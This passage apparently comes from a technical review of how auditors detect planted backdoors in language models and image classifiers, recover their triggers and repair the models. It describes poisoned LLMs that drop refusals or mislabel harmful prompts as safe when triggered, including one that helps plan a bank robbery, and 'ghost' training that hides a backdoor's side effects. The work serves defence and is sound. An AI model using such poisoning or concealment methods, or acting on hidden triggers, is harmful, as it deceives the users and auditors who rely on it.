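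The researchers put the trigger on the list, so the look-up tests how well ASR ranks a known trigger, not whether a defender would discover it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 includes any particular token only 16% of the time. A defender could try all 150,000 with about six times the computation. That would cover single-token triggers like "pls" but not "the year is 2027", because there are far too many possible phrases to try. The defender would also have to guess the trigger's position.

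Gradient search never recovered the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried adding an objective that pushed the model's internal state away from refusal. Both versions returned jailbreak suffixes, and the added objective produced more effective ones. An earlier workshop paper from the project, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

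The comparison favours the look-up, which only had to pick the trigger from a list, while GCG had to find it among all possible suffixes. The researchers also counted only the planted trigger as a success. GCG's failure isn't surprising, since many of these models had plenty of strings that led to "Sure, here is".

### When almost any token works

In one Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor, the other candidates had a median attack success rate of 53%, so about 12,000 tokens each worked on more than half of the prompts. In a Qwen3-4B model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. The planted trigger ranked first there too, but Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this is meaningless, so at least one of the 14 first places is not a real recovery.

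In two other cases, the trigger disappeared among the random tokens. It ranked 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor. Some of the blame may lie with weak backdoors. The table gives the ASR of the strongest backdoor for each target and model, followed by the false trigger rate, both in per cent:

| Target | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
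|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negativity about Musk | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Even the best refusal backdoor in Qwen3-4B raised the rate of harmful answers by only nine percentage points, so there was little for a search to find. There was also little to find with the negative-tone backdoors in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B.

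For refusals, these rates are lower than some of those in the look-up, possibly partly because the scorers differed. The look-up used a refusal classifier, while the main test used a stricter one that checks whether the reply does what the harmful request asked. A lenient scorer raises both the planted trigger's ASR and the floor.

With nothing added, the strongest version of the Qwen3-4B safety classifier labelled only 1% of harmful prompts as safe. If the look-up used that version, nearly any token in the right place could set off the target. The training data may explain this, because it contrasted prompts that carried the trigger with prompts that had nothing in its place, so training did not require the model to learn which token mattered.

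Hughes and colleagues describe such tokens as jailbreaks, but tokens that work only because of the poisoning are alternative triggers for the backdoor. Testing them on the matched control would show which description is right. If they flip the label there too, they are spurious.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can still benefit, because a model that so many strings can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is reasonable, but the defender needs some idea of how often random strings jailbreak a normal model. Another warning sign that Hughes and colleagues found also requires a baseline. The backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. Those changes were measured against the matched clean control, which their defender doesn't have.

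An attacker can also try to remove such side effects with "ghost" training, which teaches the backdoored model to match the original model's internal activations and outputs on clean inputs. This worked for negative-tone backdoors in the smaller models, with an average ASR of about 68% and a false trigger rate of about 3%. For refusals, it mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, with an average ASR of about 9%, compared with about 39% under ordinary training. In Llama-3.1-8B, ghost training ruined the model's general abilities.

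### The curvature test

Since many tokens can have a high ASR, Hughes and colleagues looked for an internal difference between planted triggers and jailbreaks. They begin with the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether it is about to refuse. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be how far the activations for prompt $x$ extend in that direction, given the weights $\theta$. The test uses the mixed second derivative

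$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

which measures how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of $M$, written $\sigma_1$, is the strongest such effect for any direction of change. For each candidate $c$, the researchers compute

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it.

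When a model refuses a request, refusal depends strongly on the weights that implement it, so $\sigma_1$ is large. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass those weights and make $\sigma_1$ drop sharply. A jailbreak should reduce refusal without weakening its dependence on those weights as much. If $\sigma_1$ is 10 without a candidate, a trigger might lower it to 2 (a ratio of 0.2), while a jailbreak might lower it only to 9 (a ratio of 0.9).

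The matrix $M$ has a row for every weight under study, so it is far too large to store. The program instead estimates $\sigma_1$ by repeatedly multiplying $M$ by vectors, and each multiplication takes about two backward passes through the model. It also considers only the weights in the last few layers. For the other kinds of target, the researchers replace the refusal direction with a direction for the target behaviour.

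The paper's filter keeps candidates with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 30%, then removes those with a high ratio. According to the paper, this eliminates most of the jailbreak-like tokens and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. However, the plot for this result shows only one value for planted triggers per model size, averaged over attack types. That average can fall below the threshold even if some individual triggers don't.

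The method section and the appendix set the threshold at 0.70, but the results use 0.80. A candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would count as a jailbreak under one rule and as a backdoor trigger under the other. The online post reports a lower figure from an earlier version, in which a curvature score combined with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The test seems useful for sorting a shortlist, but a defender would need a threshold fixed in advance and checked on new models.

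The test relies on planted triggers working differently inside the model from ordinary inputs with the same effect. Studies of a different backdoor partly support this idea. During pre-training, the developers of the Gaperon language models planted a Latin phrase that makes the models switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. But in the final layer, the model treats the two signals alike.

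In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the natural output language. Across three model sizes, three to six of the ten heads were the same, an intersection over union of 0.18 to 0.43. Because the backdoor reuses existing parts of the model, an internal test may separate planted triggers from natural inputs at some layers and fail at others. Another internal check compares the direction in which a trigger moves the activations with a known backdoor direction.

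### A trigger that covers a whole category

An auditor can't use the curvature test to determine which of several triggers the attacker planted. For one type of ToxScreen backdoor, Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the target, with ASRs of up to 97%. These names lowered the curvature ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either threshold.

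By this measure, the other presidents' names are alternative triggers, not jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent US politicians. An auditor who recovered "Barack Obama" would be right to flag the model but could easily be wrong about whom the attacker had in mind. Testing related names and some unrelated ones would show how far the category extends.

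### Natural triggers in image classifiers

Several studies have measured how common natural backdoors are in clean image classifiers. Tao and colleagues searched 20 normally trained CIFAR-10 networks for triggers of the kinds that attackers use. They accepted only triggers no larger than the corresponding planted ones. These are the average ASRs on the test set, using each network's best result over five or six target labels:

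| Kind of trigger | Average ASR on clean networks |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Faint image blended over the picture | 86.39% |
| Pattern of waves (SIG) | 68.65% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 31.50% |

A recovered patch with an ASR of 88% is therefore unremarkable on this kind of network, while a recovered warp with the same ASR would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor. A small patch isn't necessarily planted either. In a clean ImageNet network, a natural patch that covered 0.9% of the picture worked on 94% of 50,000 pictures. The planted patch in the backdoored network that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%.

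Natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second round. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean networks had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow large patches to find them all. With the limit raised to 3,200 pixels, the ABS scanner flagged more than 400 of the clean networks.

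Some of these natural triggers were copies of the feature that distinguished two similar classes. In one unpoisoned network, two of the classes were blue octagonal traffic signs with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol, and pasting it onto the first sign changed the label, which is more or less what the network should do.

EX-RAY uses this resemblance. It finds the smallest set of internal features that it can swap between pictures of the victim class and the target class to exchange their labels. It then does the same for victim pictures with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of ordinary features of the target class, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. Li and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to text when they penalised words like "magnificent".

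In TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms. But it increased missed backdoors by up to 30%, because some planted triggers also resemble features of the target class.

### What TrojAI found

In their own studies of natural triggers, described by Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the second round, there were only 2 among 72 clean test models. EX-RAY's figure of 40% is much higher, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a natural trigger can fool one scanner without fooling most of the teams' best detectors, some of which had filters for natural triggers.

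The evaluators then checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. They compared each training setting in this group with its distribution in 10,000 random groups of clean models, each as large as the misjudged group. In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small hostile changes to its input. In one language round, half of them came from just one of the 11 datasets used, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. These are only correlations, and detectors may generalise poorly to models trained on unusual data whether or not those models have natural triggers.

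A second study tested directly for natural triggers by optimising patches for both clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI's last image-classification round. The evaluators tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated each attack five times. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did.

Large patches worked on nearly all the models, clean or poisoned, because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. With small patches on the sign, only poisoned models produced attack success rates above 80%, and many of those patches had recovered the backdoor. When a planted trigger affected the class of sign under attack, 73% of these patches made the model assign the attacker's target label, and most of them also looked like the planted trigger. Once the evaluators excluded patches that shared a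 source or target label with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models gave similar results. No remaining small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

The evaluators also tried patches of random noise, plain black patches and pictures of unfamiliar signs. At the small size, noise and unfamiliar signs almost always had an ASR below 10%, while black patches sometimes did better. These results give the random-candidate floor for images and show that a patch needs the right content to work, since covering part of the sign isn't enough.

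Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers exist but are weaker than planted ones, and that they didn't appear to distort the programme's scores. This conclusion is limited to the models and kind of patch they tested. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Tao and colleagues tested, natural patches had an average ASR of 88%, so a limit of 80% would not have reliably separated them from planted triggers. Two features of the traffic-sign study may partly explain the difference: the models had adversarial training, and the evaluators accepted only patches that resembled TrojAI's own triggers.

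Shortcuts can involve things other than patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches. Someone could build a pitch on a military base to make the model mistake the base for a school. To look for such weaknesses, the evaluators fine-tuned a classifier on more than a million satellite pictures of about 60 kinds of place, and it was right 67% of the time. They then checked whether its error rate depended on the time of day, the month, the cloud cover or the map zone.

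For each class, the evaluators compared the error rate inside a range, such as an hour of the day, with the rate outside it. They divided the difference by its standard error to get a z-score, where values beyond about ±2 are unusual for a single comparison. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 had a z-score of −14.3, and a group of five map zones had a z-score of −15.5. The evaluators picked the most extreme of many possible ranges, but scores this far from zero are very unlikely to be chance.

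A high z-score does not imply a high ASR, because with a large sample even a small difference in error rates can produce a high score. The analysis also assumes that attributes such as the map zone are independent of the kind of place in the picture, which Reese and colleagues call a strong assumption. The analysis can identify possible shortcuts, but confirming one requires changing the attribute and measuring the effect. The evaluators had not yet tested whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms.

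### Natural triggers in language models

TrojAI's study "Natural Trojans for Large Language Models" tests only planted triggers, despite its title. The evaluators measured the attention weights that a poisoned model gives to its trigger. They asked one of the SaTML contest's Llama-2 models, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata, for help with robbing a bank. The model refused at first, but when the trigger was included in the prompt, it agreed enthusiastically and the trigger received a large share of the attention.

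That test used one request, and the trigger is seven tokens long. The evaluators added up the attention across the tokens of each word, which makes words split into several tokens look more important than short ones. They also found similar peaks in attention at the markers that separate speakers in the conversation.

Their other experiment was better designed because it included a clean control. They used one clean version of Gemma-2 and two versions trained to respond condescendingly, one to the trigger "thick" and the other to "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model that had learned it as a trigger than in the other two. The result is based on five prompts per trigger. Neither experiment included a jailbreak or a shortcut learned from clean data, either of which might attract as much attention as a planted trigger.

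## Finding out why a recovered trigger does not fire

Sometimes the search returns a candidate trigger, but the model behaves normally when the auditor adds the trigger to real inputs. The model may be clean, but a backdoored model can also behave this way if the search or the test is flawed.

The most useful clue is the attack success rate (ASR) during the search. If it was high, the candidate works under the search's conditions, and the auditor has to find out which condition the test changed. If it was never high, the search probably targeted the wrong kind of trigger, or the planted trigger is weak.

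| What the auditor sees | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High ASR on the search's inputs, low on new ones | Too few inputs | Search again with more inputs |
| High ASR inside the model, near zero with a real picture or text | No real input can produce the trigger | Measure the loss before and after conversion |
| ASR that changes sharply when the trigger moves | Wrong place | Try other positions |
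| Large or faint patches with a mediocre ASR | Wrong form | Try other kinds of trigger |
| Varied prompts produce the target, but no fixed string does | A topic, style or situation | Test whole groups of prompts |
| Plausible candidates that do nothing alone | Two triggers at once | Search for both together |
| A small but steady rise above the false trigger rate | A weak planted trigger | Test on many more inputs |

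Two quick checks come before any of these. One is to test the whole shortlist, not just the top candidate. In the five sentiment classifiers that Li and colleagues backdoored with "Tell me seriously", the token "seriously" always ranked in the top five but never first, behind words such as "blast" and "relief".

The other is to make sure that the search can find a trigger at all. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two searches, CSO and ML, on four language models. Both found the one-token trigger "seriously" every time. For the two-token trigger "Briefly", CSO scored between 14 and 19 out of 20 on each model, and ML scored 0 on all of them. (The paper describes the 20 as runs, but it may be counting tokens, since ten runs with a two-token trigger would also give 20.) Since CSO could find the trigger, ML probably failed because of its objective. An auditor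 can check for this problem by planting a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and running the search on it, as Li and colleagues do to choose their settings.

### Too few inputs

Searches often use very few examples. DBS, the text search by Shen and colleagues, uses 20, and a candidate can fit that many by luck. Suppose a search tries 10,000 candidates that each work on half of all sentences. The chance that a given candidate flips at least 18 of the 20 is about 0.0002, so about two candidates will look like triggers with an ASR of 90% or more. On new sentences, their ASR will be about 50%.

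Exposing a clear failure doesn't take many new inputs. The bound from *What Response Marginals Miss* requires far fewer inputs for a single candidate than for a whole search. To keep the risk of the measured ASR falling on the wrong side of the threshold below 5%, 47 inputs are enough if the true ASR is 20 percentage points from the threshold, and 185 if it is 10 points away.

The new inputs should come from the same classes as the old ones. Otherwise, a patch that works only on stop signs will seem to fail. If the candidate still fails, the auditor can repeat the search with more inputs. If the ASR during the search also drops, the original candidate probably fitted only the few inputs used to find it.

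### A trigger that no real input can produce

Some searches work on a model's internal features because the input itself is hard to optimise, but the result may have no equivalent in real pictures or text. The clearest example is *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), which searches for two-part triggers. It tests models that answer questions about a picture from the features of 36 boxes that an object detector picks out.

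The researchers first searched for a patch in the pixels, but this failed. The detector might not put a box around the patch, and even when they forced it to, the features preserved too little of a random patch to give a useful gradient. So they searched instead for a list of numbers to add to the features of all 36 boxes. They then tried to make a real patch with the same effect by adjusting the patch's pixels until the picture's features were as close as possible to the altered ones.

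The table gives the ASR of recovered triggers before and after this conversion. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among ten model designs.

| Planted trigger | In feature space | As a real patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Optimised patch | 0.93–1.00 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Plain patch and a word in the question | 0.26–0.94 | 0.00–0.24 |
| Optimised patch and a word in the question | 0.29–0.98 | 0.00–0.27 |

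Only 4 of the 40 averages for real patches exceeded 0.1, although the researchers measured them on the same few inputs they had used in the search. Some of the patches even looked like the planted ones.

The recovered trigger may fail to fire partly because it changes all 36 boxes in the same way, while a real patch mainly affects the boxes it overlaps. Changing all the boxes instead of only one raised the detection AUC for two-part backdoors from 0.72 to 0.92, but it probably also moved the recovered trigger further from anything a patch could produce.

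A high ASR in feature space is weak evidence of a backdoor. Sur and colleagues found that feature-space triggers could also change the answers of clean models. When they used only this ASR to detect two-part backdoors, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance, while using the loss gave an AUC of 0.92.

The planted patches work on these models, so suitable patches exist. An auditor could continue the search from the converted patch, optimising the model's answer instead of feature similarity. Starting there might avoid the useless gradients of a random patch, though this is only a guess.

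Text searches have the same problem when they round a mixture of tokens to a real one. Shen and colleagues explain that training covers only the embeddings of real tokens, so the model's behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. In one backdoored model, an older search called ASCC quickly reached a low loss with a mixture, but the loss was high once the search had to use single tokens.

A jump in the loss after rounding is therefore the sign to look for. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses such jumps to locate mistakes when reconstructing prompts from a model's internal activations. It doesn't involve backdoors, but its search also has to round to real tokens. In a test on 50 prompts, the search chose 443 tokens correctly and 26 incorrectly, and the running total of the loss after rounding jumped where the mistakes were. An auditor could similarly round a trigger one position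 at a time and see where the loss rises. The signal may be less clear for triggers, because the correct prompt reproduces the known activations almost exactly, while a trigger search has no known activations to match.

The next step is to search over real tokens from the start. Li and colleagues also planted the single token "mb" in Qwen3-4B classifiers. Their search over real tokens found it in all ten models for each way of poisoning the data, with or without the penalty on innocent words. DBS, PICCOLO and GBDA, which mix tokens or words, never found it. The choice of search space probably explains the difference, since the penalty did not affect the result. PICCOLO's list of 7,000 common words may not include "mb", in which case it could not have found the trigger.

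### The wrong place or brightness

A trigger can also fail because the auditor puts it in the wrong place. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), the planted trigger was a black-and-grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced its attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the rate sharply, but brightening them had no effect.

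A recovered patch may fail just because the test program resizes or crops pictures differently from the search. For one attack, mirroring the whole picture lowered the ASR to about 1%, and shrinking the picture slightly lowered it to less than 2%. Another attack's ASR stayed at about 96% after mirroring but fell to 4% after shrinking, so trying one transformation isn't enough.

Some backdoors are less sensitive. The one-pixel triggers that Dong and colleagues tested worked in many positions. But *What Response Marginals Miss* notes that attackers have trained some backdoors not to fire on near misses or to be harder to invert.

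An auditor can measure sensitivity to position by sliding the patch across the picture. A 3 × 3 pixel patch fits into a CIFAR-10 picture in 900 positions, so testing each one on 50 pictures takes 45,000 runs. Moving the patch two pixels at a time cuts this to 11,250 runs, and one of the tested positions will still be within a pixel of the right one both horizontally and vertically. For text, the auditor can try the start and end of the prompt, the gaps between sentences and the system prompt.

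### The wrong form

If the real trigger is a warp or a filter, a search for a patch may return a large, faint patch that works no better than those it finds in clean networks.

An interpretability contest at the SaTML conference in 2024 shows how much the form matters. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier, and entrants tried to show what the triggers looked like. A hundred people then tried to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Reese and colleagues report the results of TrojAI's entry, FEUD, which searches for a patch and then uses an image generator to make it easier to recognise:

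| Planted trigger | ASR of the planted trigger | People who recognised the recovered one |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on any picture (2) | 93–96% | 82–92% |
| Patch that works on one class (2) | 92–98% | 17–45% |
| Style, such as wood grain (4) | 82–100% | 5–27% |
| Ordinary object, such as a fork (4) | 31–43% | 3–88% |

Style triggers worked very reliably, but hardly anyone recognised FEUD's recovered versions of them. At least 76% of people recognised the recovered fork, sandwich and doughnut, although each of those triggers worked less than half the time. Recognition seems to have depended more on a trigger's form than on how reliably it worked. However, the contest didn't measure the ASR of the recovered triggers, and the image generator may have added recognisable details that don't help them work.

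The auditor can repeat the search with other templates, as DeBackdoor does, or use UNICORN's wider search. Either search may still miss a trigger that differs for every picture, since there is no common pattern to recover.

The auditor can also use a test that makes no assumption about the trigger's form. One such test for image classifiers, MM-BD, checks whether the model can become unusually confident in one class. Li and colleagues warn that it can miss a backdoor planted with very little poisoned data and can falsely flag a class with distinctive features of its own. But if it flags a label for which the patch search found nothing, the auditor has good reason to try other forms of trigger for that label.

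### A topic, a style or a situation

In language models, the trigger may be an idea that people can express in countless ways. Reese and colleagues warn that traditional detection is computationally infeasible in large language models when triggers are based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

A search for fixed strings can sometimes expose such a backdoor, as DBS did with Hidden Killer. DBS also perfectly separated 20 clean models from 20 with the Combination Lock backdoor, whose trigger is a pattern of replacing words with synonyms. The threshold was again chosen on the same models, and an auditor could not have identified the trigger from the strings DBS found.

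Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the idea itself in a 2025 study of Llama-3.1-8B. They assumed that the auditor already knows the target. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model produce the target when added to its internal activations on ordinary prompts. To interpret the vector, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each with a short label for what it responds to.

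The best method builds the vector directly from these features:

$$\min_{v}\; L(Dv) + \lambda\,\lVert v\rVert_1$$

Here $v$ sets how much of each feature to add, and $D$ converts the features back into activations. $L$ is the average loss for the target response on prompts without the trigger. The penalty keeps the number of features small, so that the auditor can read their labels as a description of the trigger.

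The method worked on all three toy backdoors. Each backdoor made the model give a fixed reply, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", with an attack success rate of 91% to 96% and a false trigger rate of at most 1%. In a blind test, one researcher trained the model and another tried to find the trigger, knowing only the backdoor's reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The method listed features including astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher then tested prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

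The replies contained hints about the triggers, which made the task easier. For the fruit model, though, one of the simpler methods still succeeded when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

None of the methods worked reliably in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from the warning about bananas and tried to recover the connection with peanuts. The best method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none of the top features were related to peanuts.

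They also tested whether they could recover the subject, Mars, from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in the original Llama model, which has no planted backdoor. Again the best method's vectors produced the answer without revealing the subject. A simpler method listed a feature about Martian minerals, but only at one of the three layers tested and among unrelated features such as punishment and waste.

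This resembles the failure in TIJO, because a vector that works inside the model doesn't have to match anything a user would write. Qin and colleagues leave open whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to find or the recovery methods weren't robust enough. They regard even the successes in toy settings as weak evidence.

The second half of their blind test is useful with any search. The auditor can write groups of prompts that differ in subject, style or situation, and compare how often each group produces the target. Varying one aspect at a time then shows which one matters.

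To detect triggers that vary from sentence to sentence, *CLIBE* (2024) changes the model's weights instead of its input. It adjusts one attention layer of a text classifier until the classifier assigns a set of sentences to the suspected target label. If the classifier has a backdoor, this change should carry over more easily to other sentences. In a comparison of ten clean and ten backdoored models, the loss around the changed weights was flatter in the backdoored ones, and flatter loss usually goes with better generalisation.

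CLIBE doesn't recover a trigger, and Li and colleagues got poor results when they tested it. It flagged all ten clean models in both of their main comparisons. The backdoors they tested had fixed triggers, which CLIBE wasn't designed for, but that can't explain false alarms on clean models. CLIBE also needs other clean models to set its threshold, so an auditor without any should be wary of its verdict.

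### Two triggers at once

Some backdoors need two triggers, and either one alone does nothing. Sur and colleagues compared searches of the question, the picture and both together. The table gives the AUC for detecting each kind of backdoor:

| Planted trigger | Question only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in the question | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| A plain patch in the picture | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
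| A word and a patch | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching only the question works very well when the trigger is just a word, but is useless when the word also needs a patch. Without the patch, the correct word doesn't change the answer, so the search has no basis for ranking it above other words. Testing every word with every patch soon takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 words and 1,000 patches make a million pairs.

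When the search covered both parts together, the recovered word exactly matched the planted word in 76% of the models with two-part triggers, compared with 95% when the trigger was only a word and the search covered only the question. Some misses were close, such as "horrifying" for "terrifying", while others, such as "nasa" for "stool", had no obvious connection to the planted word.

Both parts of a trigger can also be in the text. One of Qin and colleagues' toy models gave its fixed reply only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. Their simplest method, which ranks features by a single gradient, first found features related to snow but none related to fruit. When they replaced the ordinary prompts with prompts about snow, it also found features related to fruit. If a plausible candidate does nothing, an auditor can similarly add it to every input and search again for whatever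 is missing.

### A weak planted trigger

Sometimes the auditor has found the right trigger, but it rarely works. Even an exact copy of a planted trigger with an ASR of 20% will fail four times out of five.

The TrojAI evaluators studied how weak triggers affect detectors, using models they had left out of two competitive rounds because their triggers were too weak. In the question-answering round of August 2023, the official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the target when the trigger was present. Most of the weak models scored between about 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every team's submissions on the weak models, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

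In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC on the official models, whose triggers all had an ASR above 95%. On 12 models with weaker triggers, their AUCs varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

Both experiments measured detection, not the ASR of recovered triggers. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) found a similar problem in a trigger search. The best score DeBackdoor found on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 with a strong planted trigger but only 0.16 with a weak one, compared with 0.11 for a clean network.

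With rates this low, the auditor needs many more inputs to tell a weak trigger from chance. Suppose the false trigger rate is 2% and the recovered trigger raises it to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 135 independent inputs with the trigger and 135 without it. If the trigger raises the rate only to 5%, the auditor needs about 585 of each. The auditor should run the same test on a clean control, because a harmless string can also cause a small rise.

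## Using a recovered trigger to repair the model

An auditor who has found a working trigger can try to repair the model instead of discarding it. The usual method is unlearning. For a road-sign classifier with a sticker as its trigger, it works like this:

1. Collect clean pictures with correct labels.
2. Add the recovered trigger to some of them and keep the labels. A stop sign with the recovered sticker is still labelled as a stop sign.
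3. Fine-tune the suspect model on both kinds of picture.
4. Measure the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy again.

Written as a formula, the fine-tuning solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X}\Big[\ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big)+\ell\big(y, f_\theta(T_z(x))\big)\Big]$$

where $X$ holds the pictures $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $T_z$ adds the recovered trigger. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean pictures. The second removes the reason to react to the sticker. In the poisoned data the sticker predicted "speed limit", but now it appears on every kind of sign with the right label, so the network can lower its error by ignoring it.

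A variant called gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at producing the target when the trigger is present. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss can keep rising after the backdoor is gone. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports tests on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. With the planted trigger, gradient ascent removed even backdoors designed to survive repair. With a substitute trigger, it often removed the backdoor but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes BAERASER, which recovers a trigger, applies gradient ascent and limits the damage with a penalty that adapts during training.

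### The usual proof of success

Researchers normally call a repair successful if the planted trigger's ASR falls and clean accuracy doesn't. TrojAI combined the two in a score called fidelity:

$$F = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the ASR before and after the repair, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the corresponding clean accuracies. If a repair lowers the ASR from 100% to 5% and the clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.967, or about 0.92. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so repairs that damage healthy models score lower. Reese and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.52 for simple weight pruning on traffic-sign classifiers. Pruning left an ASR of 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%.

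An auditor can't compute fidelity, because that requires the planted trigger, and can only measure the ASR of the recovered trigger. The model has just been trained to ignore that trigger, so a steep fall in its ASR is weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran their trigger search on three networks with no planted backdoor. The recovered triggers moved between 74% and 90% of pictures into one class, and unlearning reduced this to below 0.3%.

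### Does repair need an accurate trigger?

Even a fall in the planted trigger's ASR doesn't prove that the defender recovered that trigger. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers can bring the ASR below 30% if the defender knows the target class. Random images contain no information about the planted trigger, so if a repair with a recovered trigger lowers the ASR from 100% to 25%, a random image might have done nearly as well.

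Some repairs use no trigger. SEAM, from the TrojAI programme, fine-tunes the model on clean inputs with random labels so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. To measure how much a recovered trigger contributes to a repair that uses one, researchers would need to repeat that repair's fine-tuning with a random pattern in place of the trigger, and again with no pattern.

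Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that recovering the trigger accurately matters, especially when attackers hide it among a picture's ordinary features. One attack on face recognition uses a smile as part of its trigger. A search for a small change that makes the network recognise a certain person may return that person's face instead of the trigger, and unlearning the face may leave the backdoor intact.

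The method pushes each picture away from its own class rather than towards a chosen target, so it is less likely to draw the target's features. It also restricts the search to places where the suspect model and a model trained on the defender's clean data differ in how strongly they react to changes. This table gives the results for six backdoors, sorted by how much the recovered trigger differs from the planted one. Misclassification counts any wrong label, so it isn't quite the same as the recovered trigger's ASR.

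| Network and planted trigger | Average pixel difference | Pictures misclassified with recovered trigger | Planted trigger's ASR before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two patches | 0.003 | 99% | 89.06% | 0.04% |
| Digits, one patch | 0.005 | 99% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, one patch | 0.022 | 94% | 100% | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.071 | 99% | 100% | 0.22% |
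| Digits, waves | 0.229 | 99% | 99.42% | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, waves | 0.290 | 82% | 100% | 2.60% |

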